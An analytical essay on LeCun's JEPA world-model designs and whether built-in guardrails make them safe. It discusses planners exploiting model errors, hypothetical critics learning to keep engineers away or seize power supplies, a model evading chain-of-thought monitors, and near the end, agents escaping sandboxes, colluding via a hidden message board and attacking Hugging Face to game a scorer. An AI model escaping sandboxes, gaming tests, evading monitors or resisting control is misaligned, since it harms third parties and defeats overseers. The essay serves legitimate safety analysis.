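LeCun prefers to add a term to the training error that penalises uninformative lists. The VICReg method requires each number in the list to vary by a minimum amount across examples, so the encoder can't produce the same list every time. It also discourages the numbers from duplicating each other, because the encoder could otherwise meet that requirement by repeating a single fact hundreds of times.

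SIGReg, which LeCun and Randall Balestriero published in 2025, goes further and pushes the lists towards a particular distribution, a cloud of points spread equally in all directions. Checking the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so the method takes the cloud's shadow along randomly chosen lines and tests whether each shadow is a bell curve. A theorem guarantees that if the shadow along every line is right, the whole cloud is right. In practice, about a thousand lines are enough. A collapsed encoder would produce a single point, which fails the test.

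V-JEPA 2, Meta's large video model, uses distillation. A second encoder, which is a slow-moving average of the first, produces the predictor's targets. Training never adjusts this second encoder directly to make the predictions easier, so it can't directly push the encoder toward a constant output. This works well, but LeCun lists as a disadvantage in his Harvard slides that "we don't completely understand why it works!"

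The full JEPA has an extra input, *z*, for information about the future that the past doesn't contain. Setting *z* to different values gives different predictions, such as the person stepping left or stepping right. If *z* could carry unlimited information, it could contain the answer, which would give the network another shortcut, so training has to keep *z* as uninformative as possible.

### V-JEPA 2 and its robot arm

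LeCun's group at Meta came closest to a working version of the planner in June 2025, with the system described in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict the representation of the hidden parts. This taught it how things tend to move, but nothing about the effects of its own actions. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video and a record of the arm's movements. The clips included failed attempts and had no labels identifying the intended task.

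The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They set each task by giving it a photograph of the goal. The system encoded the photograph, predicted where various movements would lead, and chose the movement whose predicted representation was closest to the goal's. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates human demonstrations and goes straight from image to action, much like LeCun's Mode-1. The table gives the average success rate over ten attempts in each laboratory.

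| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it somewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it somewhere | 65% | 10% |

This is good evidence for LeCun's claim that a machine can learn about the world mostly by watching and then plan in places it has never seen. But the system had only twenty attempts per task, and it did better at picking things up and placing them than at just grasping them, even though the longer job includes a grasp. This is probably because the researchers gave it more help with the longer job. They supplied photographs of the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place, and the system worked towards each in turn for a fixed number of steps. In LeCun's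 design, the upper levels of the planner are supposed to find subgoals like these without human help.

The system was also slow. For each movement it tried 800 possibilities, kept the best, tried more like them, and repeated this ten times, which took 16 seconds on one graphics processor. A pick-and-place job of 18 movements therefore needed almost five minutes of planning. Cosmos, a rival world model that generates video, took four minutes for each movement even with a tenth as many possibilities, and never completed a pick-and-place job. So predicting abstract representations seems to take much less computation than predicting pictures, as LeCun says, although both systems looked only one movement ahead in this comparison.

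Assran and colleagues explain that planning further ahead is difficult because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and because predictions get worse as the model feeds each one into the next. LeCun considers the second problem fatal in language models. The robot deals with it by taking a new picture after every movement and planning again. If that is enough to make his own design work, he can't treat accumulating errors as fatal to language models, which can also correct themselves along the way.

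The researchers also had to move the camera by hand until they found a position that worked. The base of the arm was often out of view, so the system had trouble identifying directions.

### LeWorldModel and other systems from 2026

Much of the work since then has gone into making these models smaller and easier to train. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, March 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, presents a JEPA that learns its encoder and predictor together, directly from images and actions, using SIGReg to prevent collapse. The model has 15 million parameters, compared with more than a billion in the largest version of V-JEPA 2, and one graphics processor can train it in a few hours.

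LeWorldModel completes a plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, an earlier world model that relies on a large ready-made image encoder. It was also better than DINO-WM at pushing a block into position, though slightly worse at moving a cube with a simulated robot arm. It did worst against its rivals on the easiest test, getting from one room to another. Maes and colleagues suggest that this simple environment has too little variety to fill the round cloud that SIGReg requires.

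The researchers also tested whether the model had learned any physics by measuring its surprise, the gap between what it predicted and what happened next. Surprise rose sharply when an object jumped to another place, but not significantly when an object changed colour. That is a sensible priority for a machine that has to move things around. All these tests used simple simulations, and the researchers say the model can still plan only a short way ahead. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) followed in June.

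These planners also need information about which action caused which change, and ordinary video doesn't include it. LeCun's Brown slides include a January 2026 project on inferring the actions from the video itself. If it works well, robots could learn the effects of actions from internet video instead of from recordings of other robots.

### AMI Labs' industrial plans

According to the Brown slides, AMI Labs' long-term aim is to become "the main provider of intelligent systems". The slides list healthcare, manufacturing, aerospace, defence and finance among its possible markets. In the slides, the promised systems remember, plan at several levels, handle new tasks without training, and are "controllable and safe".

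One of LeCun's examples is a jet engine, which has more than a thousand sensors. A JEPA could learn from their readings how the engine behaves and then predict what would happen if somebody changed a setting. He hopes the same method will work for living things, though in the slides he asks whether it could produce causal models of any complex system, including human cells, organs and bodies.

Factories and engines are probably the easiest places to start. Industrial plants have used model-predictive control for decades, and their guardrails are often simple because a sensor measures the quantity that matters. For example, engineers can require a turbine's predicted temperature to stay below a set limit. It is harder to write a guardrail for carrying a knife past someone, because no sensor measures how dangerous that is.

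### What the existing systems leave out

In April 2026 LeCun's slides still called the complete architecture a "long-term vision". The two best-documented planners show how much is missing:

| Part of the design | V-JEPA 2 robot system | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Yes | Yes |
| World model that takes actions into account | Yes | Yes |
| Actor that searches for a plan | Yes, by repeated sampling | Yes, by repeated sampling |
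| Short-term memory | Recent images only | Recent images only |
| Fixed intrinsic cost | No | No |
| Trained critic | No | No |
| Configurator | No, people set the goals | No, people set the goals |
| Planning at several levels | No, people supply the subgoals | No |
| Safety guardrail | No | No |

Both systems have the parts that predict and search, and these are real achievements. They lack nearly everything that is supposed to govern what the machine wants. Their entire cost function is the distance between the predicted result and a picture of the goal:

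cost = ‖s(T) − s(goal)‖

LeWorldModel squares this distance, and V-JEPA 2 adds up the differences between the individual numbers, but neither has a term for anything that might go wrong on the way. If a person's hand were between the arm and the cup, nothing in the calculation would steer the arm around it, except that an injured hand would make the final scene differ from the goal picture. DINO-WM also plans by distance to a target, according to the diagram in LeCun's slides. Those slides show guardrails as boxes in the general design, but the planners that produced the robot results don't have them.

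V-JEPA 2 does have one hard limit, which is that its planner considers only movements of up to about 13 centimetres at a time. This shows how easily a search can be kept within a limit, but the researchers added this one because the training data contained few larger movements and the model predicted them badly. It restricts the size of each movement, not the consequences, so the arm could still hit someone while staying within the limit.

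A guardrail of the kind LeCun describes would have to recognise danger in a predicted state. In V-JEPA 2, that state is a grid of about 360,000 numbers that no engineer chose or labelled. LeWorldModel's states have only 192 numbers each, and Maes and colleagues could read a block's position from them quite accurately with a simple probe. Engineers could probably use a probe like that to keep the block out of a forbidden area, but they would have to train the probe on examples, so this guardrail would itself contain a learned part.

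## Whether built-in guardrails would make such a system safe

LeCun has always presented his guardrails as more than an improvement on today's safety training. In a February 2026 post, which *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that an objective-driven system must "by construction" fulfil the goal people give it and abide by its guardrails. In the same post he called language models "intrinsically unsafe" because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text.

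A language model's good behaviour comes from further training, which can never cover every question, as LeCun said in his interview with Manyika. Someone who wants a recipe for poison can therefore look for a strange wording that gets past the model's training.

In LeCun's design, a request only sets the task. The guardrail is a separate calculation that the system applies to every plan, without using the request as an input. You could tell the robot with the kitchen knife that this is an emergency, that you built it, or that the person by the counter is a dummy. People have gotten past language models' safeguards with stories as flimsy as these, but Plan A, which goes straight past the person, would still score 6 for danger against a limit of 3, so the robot would rule it out.

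This is a real advantage, but what it guarantees is the result of a calculation. The planner makes sure that the danger score of each predicted state stays under the limit, whereas people want nobody to get cut. The first leads to the second only if five things are true:

1. People can write guardrails that capture what they mean.
2. The world model foresees every violation.
3. The search does not find plans that look safe only because the model is wrong.
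4. The trained parts of the system, above all the critic, acquire no aims of their own.
5. Developers use the design and leave the guardrails in.

LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that designing guardrails would not be simple, that there was no silver bullet and no mathematical proof of safety, and that people would correct the guardrails as machines did unexpected things. This is compatible with his "by construction" claim, because the architecture is supposed to guarantee that a machine follows whatever guardrails it has. People are supposed to find the right guardrails through trial and error.

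### Rules about knives and rules about people

The guardrails LeCun has suggested vary widely in difficulty. In The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, his examples include subservience to humans, empathy, and many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

Engineers could write the knife rule today. Let *d* be the predicted distance in centimetres between the blade and the nearest person. The guardrail cost could then be

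G = max(0, 50 − *d*)

with a limit of zero, so that the robot rejects any plan that brings the blade within half a metre of somebody. The robot needs a trained network to recognise blades and people, but engineers can test that network on thousands of labelled pictures and then send the robot past a dummy.

Even this rule doesn't quite match what people intend. It forbids the robot to hand a knife to a cook who asks for one, but lets the robot leave a knife on the floor where a toddler will find it. When designers discover such cases, they can add exceptions and further rules, as LeCun expects them to. Most of the mistakes would be small enough to learn from.

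Nobody knows how to write "submission to humans" as an equation. There is no distance to measure, and the designers have to decide which humans the machine should obey. A mother might tell a robot to put a knife away while her son tells it to bring the knife upstairs, or a burglar might tell it to unlock the door. The company that made it, the customer and a court may also want different things. Deciding whom the robot obeys is a political choice as well as a technical one, and a rule to obey the owner gives other people little protection from an owner who wants to harm them.

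LeCun anticipated that last problem. He gave Fridman two guardrails, "obey humans" and "don't obey humans if it's hurting other humans within limits". Fridman said he had heard that before somewhere, and LeCun answered, "Yes, maybe in a book." They were presumably thinking of Isaac Asimov's robot stories, in which similar laws keep producing unintended results. The second guardrail depends almost entirely on the meaning of "within limits". Surgeons, dentists, bailiffs and managers who dismiss someone all hurt people, and a programmer would need a function that separates these cases from assault.

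People can talk an obedient machine into things. The knife rule is immune to persuasion because it applies no matter what anyone says. To follow an obedience rule, though, the machine has to work out who is speaking and what they want, so a convincing impostor could get it to do harm without breaking the rule. The claim that nobody can talk the system out of its guardrails therefore holds for the simplest guardrails but not for the one meant to keep people in charge.

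Empathy raises a different problem. In his 2022 paper, LeCun suggests that a machine's cost could be low when it perceives joy in people nearby. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who wrote a long critique of the paper, offered his best guess at how this would be built. People would watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether the humans in it were happy or in pain. Engineers would then train a network to predict the ratings and freeze it inside the cost module.

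Byrnes then imagined an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on a heroin drip, so that they deliriously thank it for continuing. The network would give this the maximum score for joy, company and praise, and would detect no pain. Byrnes didn't claim that the AI would do exactly this, but he guessed that some failure of this general kind was pretty likely and saw no strong reason to expect otherwise.

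His example works best against a drive that the machine tries to satisfy as fully as possible. LeCun's more recent wording, which treats guardrails as limits on the pursuit of a task, is less vulnerable to it, because a machine that only has to keep distress below some level gains nothing by reducing it further. But suppose a cleaning robot has such a limit and its noise upsets someone in the house. The robot could satisfy the limit by working quietly or by secretly sedating the person. If sedation gets the floor clean sooner, the robot needs another guardrail to stop it from choosing that option.

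LeCun compares guardrails to the instincts that evolution hardwired into animals, but his own example shows how imprecise these can be. He pointed out that, as a side effect of parental instincts, people and many other animals also nurture helpless creatures of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat. He meant this as encouragement. But evolution was selecting for the care of offspring, so when people spend heavily on a pet, a built-in drive has attached itself to something other than its target.

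LeCun can respond as he did to Russell in 2019, that people revise objectives when the effects are bad, as they revise laws. This is a good answer for the toddler and the cook, but it depends on the machine letting people make the revision. If the world model predicts that a new guardrail would slow down the task, preventing the change would help the planner complete it, just as protecting itself from its off switch would help the coffee robot. Designers would also have to write a guardrail against interfering with revisions, and nobody knows how to write that one or the one for obedience.

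### Dangers missing from the prediction

A guardrail can only catch a danger that appears in the predicted states. Suppose the robot's plan takes nine seconds and leaves the knife at the edge of the counter, and a child comes home an hour later. The predicted states don't include the child, so the guardrail allows the plan.

LeCun's design looks further ahead in two ways: it uses the critic, a trained network that estimates future costs, and it plans at several levels. Planning at several levels creates a difficulty for the guardrails because the higher levels leave out detail. The top-level plan for his trip to Paris includes an airport but no pedestrians, so the system has to apply "don't run people over" at the lowest level.

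That is fine for a guardrail against running people over, which takes a second or two. But losing control of a machine would take months or years, so the system would have to check guardrails against extinction at the top level, where its predictions contain the least detail.

JEPA training also discards details that are hard to predict, whether or not they matter for safety. People are harder to predict than furniture, so the sudden movement of a hand could be lost. LeWorldModel's insensitivity to changes of colour hardly matters for pushing blocks around, but it would be worrying if the guardrail depended on a warning light turning red.

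LeCun gives a partial answer in the interview with Manyika, where he says future systems should be able to predict how reliable their predictions are. A planner could then treat an uncertain state as a dangerous one. Engineers can already estimate this uncertainty, for example by training several models and checking where they disagree. Replanning after every movement also helps with dangers the robot didn't predict.

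LeCun raised the idea of reliability while explaining curiosity, and he advised taking the uncertain action, observing the result and correcting the model. That suits an infant dropping toys from a highchair, but a robot holding a knife should avoid uncertain actions. The same estimate of doubt must therefore sometimes encourage an action and sometimes forbid it. The system has to distinguish these situations, and LeCun's design assigns that kind of decision to the configurator, the module it describes least clearly.

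An attacker may also be able to trick the machine, even if nobody can persuade it. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) describes attacks in which small changes to a camera image mislead a world model.

### Plans that look safe because the model is wrong

Ordinary errors become much more dangerous when a machine searches for the best plan. In the knife example, the robot rejected Plan A because its world model predicted a danger of 6. Suppose that the model now underestimates how far the arm will swing, and predicts 2. Everything else stays the same:

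| | Seconds | Predicted danger | Real danger | Allowed under a limit of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: straight past | 4 | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| Plan B: round the table | 9 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Plan C: wait | 20 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The robot chooses Plan A because it is the fastest plan that passes. It then violates the constraint in the kitchen, even though the plan satisfied the constraint in the calculation.

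A planner that searches through many plans is likely to find a dangerous one that its world model wrongly predicts is safe, even if the model rarely makes that mistake. If a model mistook only 1% of dangerous plans for safe ones, a robot that considered one dangerous plan would reject it 99 times out of 100. But the planner in the V-JEPA 2 experiments tried 800 possibilities at a time. If 500 of these were dangerous short cuts, and the errors fell at random, about five would look safe. The chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Since short cuts are quick, the search would tend to choose one of those five over a plan that really was safe.

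LeCun co-wrote a 2025 paper on this problem, *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. It explains that a planner often proposes action sequences unlike those in the training data. These take the world model into situations it has rarely or never seen, where it makes large errors. To reduce these errors, the researchers run the proposed plans in a simulator, record where they actually lead, and train the model further on the results.

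That paper dealt with planners that use gradients to find small changes that lower a plan's cost. Researchers had thought that planners that sample many plans and keep the best, as V-JEPA 2's does, were more robust. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) found in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* that these planners can fail in the same way.

Tian and colleagues tested three world models that other researchers had released, including LeWorldModel and DINO-WM. Their main planner samples 300 sequences of actions in each of 30 rounds. Experimenters usually judge such a planner by how an episode ends. They instead carried out the planner's current plan after every round, always from the same starting position, to see whether more searching improved the plan.

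On one task, a simulated agent has to get through a door in a wall. DINO-WM's plan worked in 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Meanwhile, the predicted cost kept falling over the 30 rounds, so the plans were improving by the model's measure. For many of these problems, the planner had found a working plan and then replaced it with one that scored better but failed.

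Of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven ended up failing between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at an earlier point. The other six failed at most 8%, and two of those six failed none.

The trouble at the wall came from a mundane mistake in the training data, where the stored positions didn't match the video frames. The model had learned to underestimate by half how far an action moves the agent, and the search exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues trained the model further on corrected positions, its success rate rose from 39% to 82%. But the model's ordinary test error had looked normal, so someone who relied on that check would have had no reason to look for the mistake.

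Keeping the machine to familiar actions is not enough either. On another task, in which a robot arm moves a cube, only 3% of the actions fell outside the range of the training data. LeWorldModel's planner still failed on 16% of the problems it had previously solved, because it combined acceptable actions into a sequence whose outcome the model predicted wrongly. Limiting each action to the familiar range did not change that figure.

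The predicted futures also looked realistic. For all but one of the failing plans at the wall, the model predicted an end state as close to the training data as a real video frame would be. None of the scores that Tian and colleagues calculated from the predictions reliably distinguished plans that would fail from plans that would work.

These experiments measured whether plans reached their goals, and none of the systems had a guardrail. But a guardrail would use the same predicted states. If a model can predict that an agent has gone through the door when it is on the wrong side of the wall, a similar mistake could make the predicted position of the knife wrong by half a metre, and the guardrail would not be triggered.

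Tian and colleagues also found a repair. They trained a small second network to infer what movement would connect two consecutive predicted states, and they penalized plans whose movements didn't match its answer. This raised success on the wall task from 39% to 76% and added no more than 3.1% to planning time on the tasks where they measured this. LeCun could fairly cite this as the kind of step-by-step improvement he predicts. However, when the researchers doubled the search to 60 rounds, success with the repair fell to 65% on the wall task, although it held up on two others. The longer search may have started to find plans that exploit errors in the second network too.

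Replanning is another defence. When the agent could stop after a shorter search, act and then plan again, it solved 88% of the wall problems without the repair. But replanning helps more with reaching goals than with enforcing guardrails, because an agent that ends up on the wrong side of a wall can try again, while a robot that has cut someone can't undo the injury.

### What the trained parts might learn to want

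A planner's wrong predictions would matter less if the machine could always recognise a bad result. Much of that judgement comes from the critic, and Byrnes argues that the critic poses another unsolved alignment problem.

He argues that the critic has to judge plans unlike anything in its memory, especially in a machine capable of inventing new technology. Some of its judgements will be badly wrong, and the search will favour any plan that the critic wrongly scores as excellent. The same mechanism sent DINO-WM's agent to the wrong side of the wall, but here the error is about how good a result is. The machine might then keep pursuing something nobody asked for, and an outside observer would find this hard to distinguish from the machine having its own aim.

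A critic could also learn an unwelcome aim from accurate experience. The fixed drives in LeCun's design include a counterpart of pain, which would respond to things like excessive force on the joints. Suppose engineers servicing the robot have to bend its arms, which triggers that response. The critic would learn to predict a high cost soon after an engineer approaches, and the planner would start to favor plans that keep engineers away, even though nobody had designed it to avoid human control.

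Byrnes thinks some of the fixed drives point in this direction even without any learning. A robot that has an equivalent of hunger and realises people might decline to recharge it has a reason to get control of its own electricity supply. Removing hunger wouldn't be enough, because a machine that wants to design a better solar cell also needs electricity. This is Russell's coffee argument applied to the components of an actual proposal.

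How much damage a misguided critic can do depends on how engineers combine it with the guardrails. If the guardrails are hard limits, the critic can only choose among the plans they allow. But the 2022 paper adds the fixed costs and the critic's predictions together in a single weighted sum, so a large enough error by the critic can outweigh a fixed cost. Beyond the end of the plan, the guardrails have no predicted states to check, so the critic takes their place.

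In the Paris talk that Language Log transcribed, LeCun called for systems that are safe by design and not by fine-tuning. But the reflexes in his proposed system are also trained, and they bypass the cost module, so, like a language model, they are safe only if training has made them safe.

If the world model keeps learning, the meaning of the numbers in its states can change, while a fixed guardrail still applies the old meanings. Byrnes asked how the cost module was supposed to stay immutable then. Engineers could freeze the world model as well, or retest every guardrail after each update. Either would work for a machine in a factory, but LeCun wants to build a machine that learns continually from what it sees.

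LeCun generally answers such worries by proposing to start with weak systems. He told Fridman that people would first build machines about as smart as a cat, learn how to put guardrails in them, and then improve the machines and the guardrails together. He called it "ridiculous" to think that everyone would die if engineers got something slightly wrong.

Testing weak systems first would catch many failures, but it is better at finding clumsy ones than ones that require skill. A cat-level robot that avoided engineers would probably roll away from them, and somebody would notice. A much more capable robot might schedule its servicing for busy days or report that nothing needed repair. Both could have learned the same preference, but a fix that stopped the first from rolling away might not stop the second from avoiding engineers in its own way.

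*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a collection of replies to Byrnes, defends the architecture by proposing changes to it. Its author concedes that the design isn't provably safe, but says the same of its practical rivals, including training language models on human feedback. This is a reasonable defence of working on the design, but it does little to support LeCun's claim that his systems would be safe in a way that language models can never be.

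Byrnes doesn't think the problem is hopeless. People are sometimes kind, so something in the brain must produce kindness, and he guesses that the brain's counterpart of the cost module would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines to write down. As far as he knows, nobody can say what those lines are. He has been trying to find out for years and has invited LeCun to help.

### Whether developers would leave the guardrails in

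Even a perfect guardrail protects people only from the machines that have one. LeCun told Fridman that there is every incentive to make AI submissive to people, and for many products he is obviously right, since few customers would buy a household robot known to attack its owners.

The incentive is weaker when somebody else gets hurt, and guardrails can slow a system down. In the knife example, the limit lengthens the job from four seconds to nine, so a warehouse that loosened it would move more goods. A thief, an army or an impatient researcher might remove it, and nobody could stop them if the model were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and modify it. LeCun wants the fixed cost functions to be protected from outside modification as well as from learning, but that is hard to enforce against someone who has a copy of the software.

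His answer is that good AI will deal with the rest. He told Fridman that some developers will fail, and that "my smart AI police" will then act against "your rogue AI". This in effect replaces the fifth condition with a contest between AI systems. The police would need working guardrails, so they would have to meet the first four conditions, and they would have to win while respecting limits that their opponents had removed. LeCun expects them to have the advantage because bad people won't have better technology than good people. That is a prediction about who will own the most powerful machines, which no architecture can guarantee.

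LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes for the rogue agent incidents of 2026, according to Constantin. In Seoul, he said the incidents had mainly exposed flaws in existing protection that better architecture and safety engineering could fix, 박 reported. He may be right about the cause. But a sandbox is a much older and simpler safeguard than a guardrail inside a learned world model, and some of the richest companies in the industry had failed to build one that worked, even with their reputations at stake. If he is right, their failure at the simpler task is a reason to doubt that developers will do the harder one properly.

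LeCun has also said that companies would stop if a system proved unsafe. In *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, which records one of his online arguments, a commenter points out that "we will see the threat and stop" is a different claim from "there is no threat". Someone who believes the first has good reason to support measuring the danger and creating institutions that can slow development. The commenter thinks the real disagreement is over how much warning people would get and how reliably a company like Meta would stop.

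### Which problems engineers can already solve

For a turbine, LeCun's promise is close to ordinary engineering. The guardrail is simple, engineers have long records to test the world model against, and they can restrict the search to settings close to those they have tried. The controller doesn't need reflexes and may need only a short planning horizon.

A household robot is harder, but known methods cover much of what it requires. Engineers can measure distances, estimate uncertainty, replan often, correct the world model in simulation, and start with dummies and blunt knives. Accidents would still happen. LeCun accepts that no design is perfectly safe, and it would be unfair to demand perfect safety from his when no kitchen appliance achieves it.

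Three of the problems are still unsolved. Nobody can yet write obedience or empathy as a function that a machine could safely use as a guardrail. Researchers have only partial remedies for planners that exploit errors in their world models. And there is no reliable way to find out how a trained critic will rate situations that were not in its training data.

All three problems get worse as the machine becomes more capable. A superintelligent planner would search harder, so it would find more of its model's mistakes and consider plans further from anything in its training data. Its most important guardrails would concern people rather than distances. LeCun has a good argument that his design could make a robot arm safer than one run by a language model, but he has not shown that the argument holds for a machine that could outwit its designers, which is the case that worries Hinton and Bengio.

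## Whether AI can be made safe the way aircraft were

LeCun doesn't expect anyone to solve these problems in advance. In Paris in June 2023, he said that people fear AI because they cannot imagine how engineers could make it safe. He compared this to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anybody had invented one. Engineers later made jets "incredibly reliable and safe", and he predicted the same for AI, according to 21st Century Chronicle.

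His argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can say how to make a machine safe before it exists, so the lack of an answer today doesn't mean there will never be one.
2. AI will improve gradually. A machine as capable as a rat may come first, and it won't take over the world.
3. Engineers will find the flaws while the machines are still weak, and fix them. Meanwhile the machines will run in a data centre "with an off switch".
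4. If a system turns out to be unsafe, "you just don't build it".

In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that developing AI is safer than building jets if people set proper safety standards. 박 reported that he also said AI evolves gradually in many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule over people.

LeCun is right about the first step. Someone in 1930 who called safe jet travel impossible because he couldn't describe a safe engine would have been wrong. But anyone who promised safe jets in 1930 would have been guessing, so the comparison leaves the question open. (The date is a little unlucky, since Frank Whittle, one of the turbojet's inventors, applied for his patent that January.)

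The early history of jet airliners shows what the other steps involve. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. In January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped flying its Comets, made some changes without knowing the cause, and resumed flights in March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up, killing 21. The British government withdrew permission for the aircraft to fly. Investigators put a whole fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal failed from fatigue. Manufacturers everywhere learned from the result.

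Repeated improvement did make jets safe, as LeCun says. But nobody can overlook a missing airliner, and the investigators who found the cause of the crashes didn't work for de Havilland. Everyone outside the plane also survived each crash and could learn from it.

### Failures that nobody can correct

Trial and error is a bad method when one error could be final. Suppose the first generation of a machine has a 5% chance of a terrible failure, and engineers halve that chance with each new generation. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one failure is nearly 10%. That would be a very good record if the failure were a plane crash, but if it were the permanent loss of human control, the risk would be within the range Hinton gives for extinction.

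LeCun can answer that small failures will come first and teach engineers how to avoid the large ones. That may not work for AI as it does for metal fatigue, which doesn't become harder to detect as aircraft improve. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The blogger Zvi quotes both findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and adds that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape "for now". If these trends continue, engineers will see fewer of the flaws in stronger models, even if there are just as many.

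AI has also not improved in the order LeCun expected, from the level of a rat to presumably that of a cat and then a person. Language models became very good at mathematics and programming before any robot could clear a table. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra at its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, although by LeCun's measure the model understands the physical world less well than a cat does. AI can therefore improve gradually on average and still pass human level in one dangerous skill, without engineers first having a rat-level system to practise on.

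### Competition and the speed of research

People do sometimes stop building things that aren't safe. Airlines gave up hydrogen airships after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, though aeroplanes were already replacing them. But companies realised leaded petrol wasn't safe and still sold it for decades after workers who made it died of lead poisoning in 1924, because it was profitable and most of the harm fell on other people.

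Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, shares LeCun's confidence in companies. In September 2026, he said that they can regulate their pace as much as they want and that "You don't need some adult to tell you to do that." The Dong-Ilbo's *The market cannot police AI on its own* (2026) answered that as technology companies grow, they depend more on outside investors, who worry about share prices and revealing weaknesses to competitors. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the industry slow down until safety measures caught up. The Korea Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026) reported that Anthropic could carry out one part of his plan alone, but that other parts required coordination with rival companies and governments.

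Aircraft engineers also had plenty of time. Whittle's first engine ran in 1937, and the Boeing 707, which made jet travel common, entered service in 1958. AI engineers may have much less time if AI does part of the research. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, one level below Critical. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months, or by September 2027 at the latest, an AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet. He runs a company that builds such agents, so he knows the technology well but also has an interest in how people see it.

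LeCun's argument depends on whether engineers can correct a flaw before a stronger model arrives. If they need three months and a much stronger model appears every year, they have nine months to spare. But if AI cuts the gap between models to two months, the stronger model arrives before they have fixed the old one.

OpenAI's rating doesn't show that this has happened. It describes what a model can do, but research also needs experiments, which take time and computers no matter how fast the code is written. AI can also speed up the corrections. OpenAI now uses its own models to attack its sandboxes and look for weaknesses, and automated monitors to watch what agents do. If safety work speeds up as much as everything else, engineers are no worse off. But some delays have little to do with research. A team may notice something odd and not tell the people who need to know, as happened at OpenAI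 in 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness, and the agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but agents found a way to communicate, got onto the internet, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

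In August, OpenAI described the attack in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own findings on the same day. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. They ran their own programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a cluster of its research computers.

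The trouble began with tasks that may have had no solution. Before July, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce flags without solving anything. But some had read a published description of the test and believed the automatic scorer would also check how they got their flags, so they looked for a way to fool it.

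Wijk and colleagues think this was the main motive for the attack. The agents hoped Hugging Face held records of other attempts at the test, which would show how the scorer worked. They were mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

The agents were trying to pass a test, not to gain power, and LeCun is entitled to say so. In a summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) notes that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Some agreed to ruin their own chances, or end their own runs, to gather information for the others. This is nearly the opposite of the self-preservation that researchers have found in laboratory experiments.

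The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also asked them to examine only 7–13 July, so they did not investigate what happened during training or the later attack on OpenAI itself. The company had started tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the message board.

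Other companies besides OpenAI have had such problems. Anthropic has reported agents that escaped from sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Whether the sandboxes were at fault

LeCun told *Fortune* on 1 October that he had "zero concerns" about these incidents. (The headline applied the phrase to human extinction, which the article says he isn't worried about "at all".) "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. They should have been in sandboxes, "but the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable" and thought many AI companies lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Forlini adds that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent,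 also blamed OpenAI's management for the attack.

The sandboxes were leaky because they gave the agents access to a shared internal service for downloading software, and that service could reach the internet. The agents used it both to leave messages for each other and to get out. OpenAI had also switched off many of its usual protections to see what the models could do.

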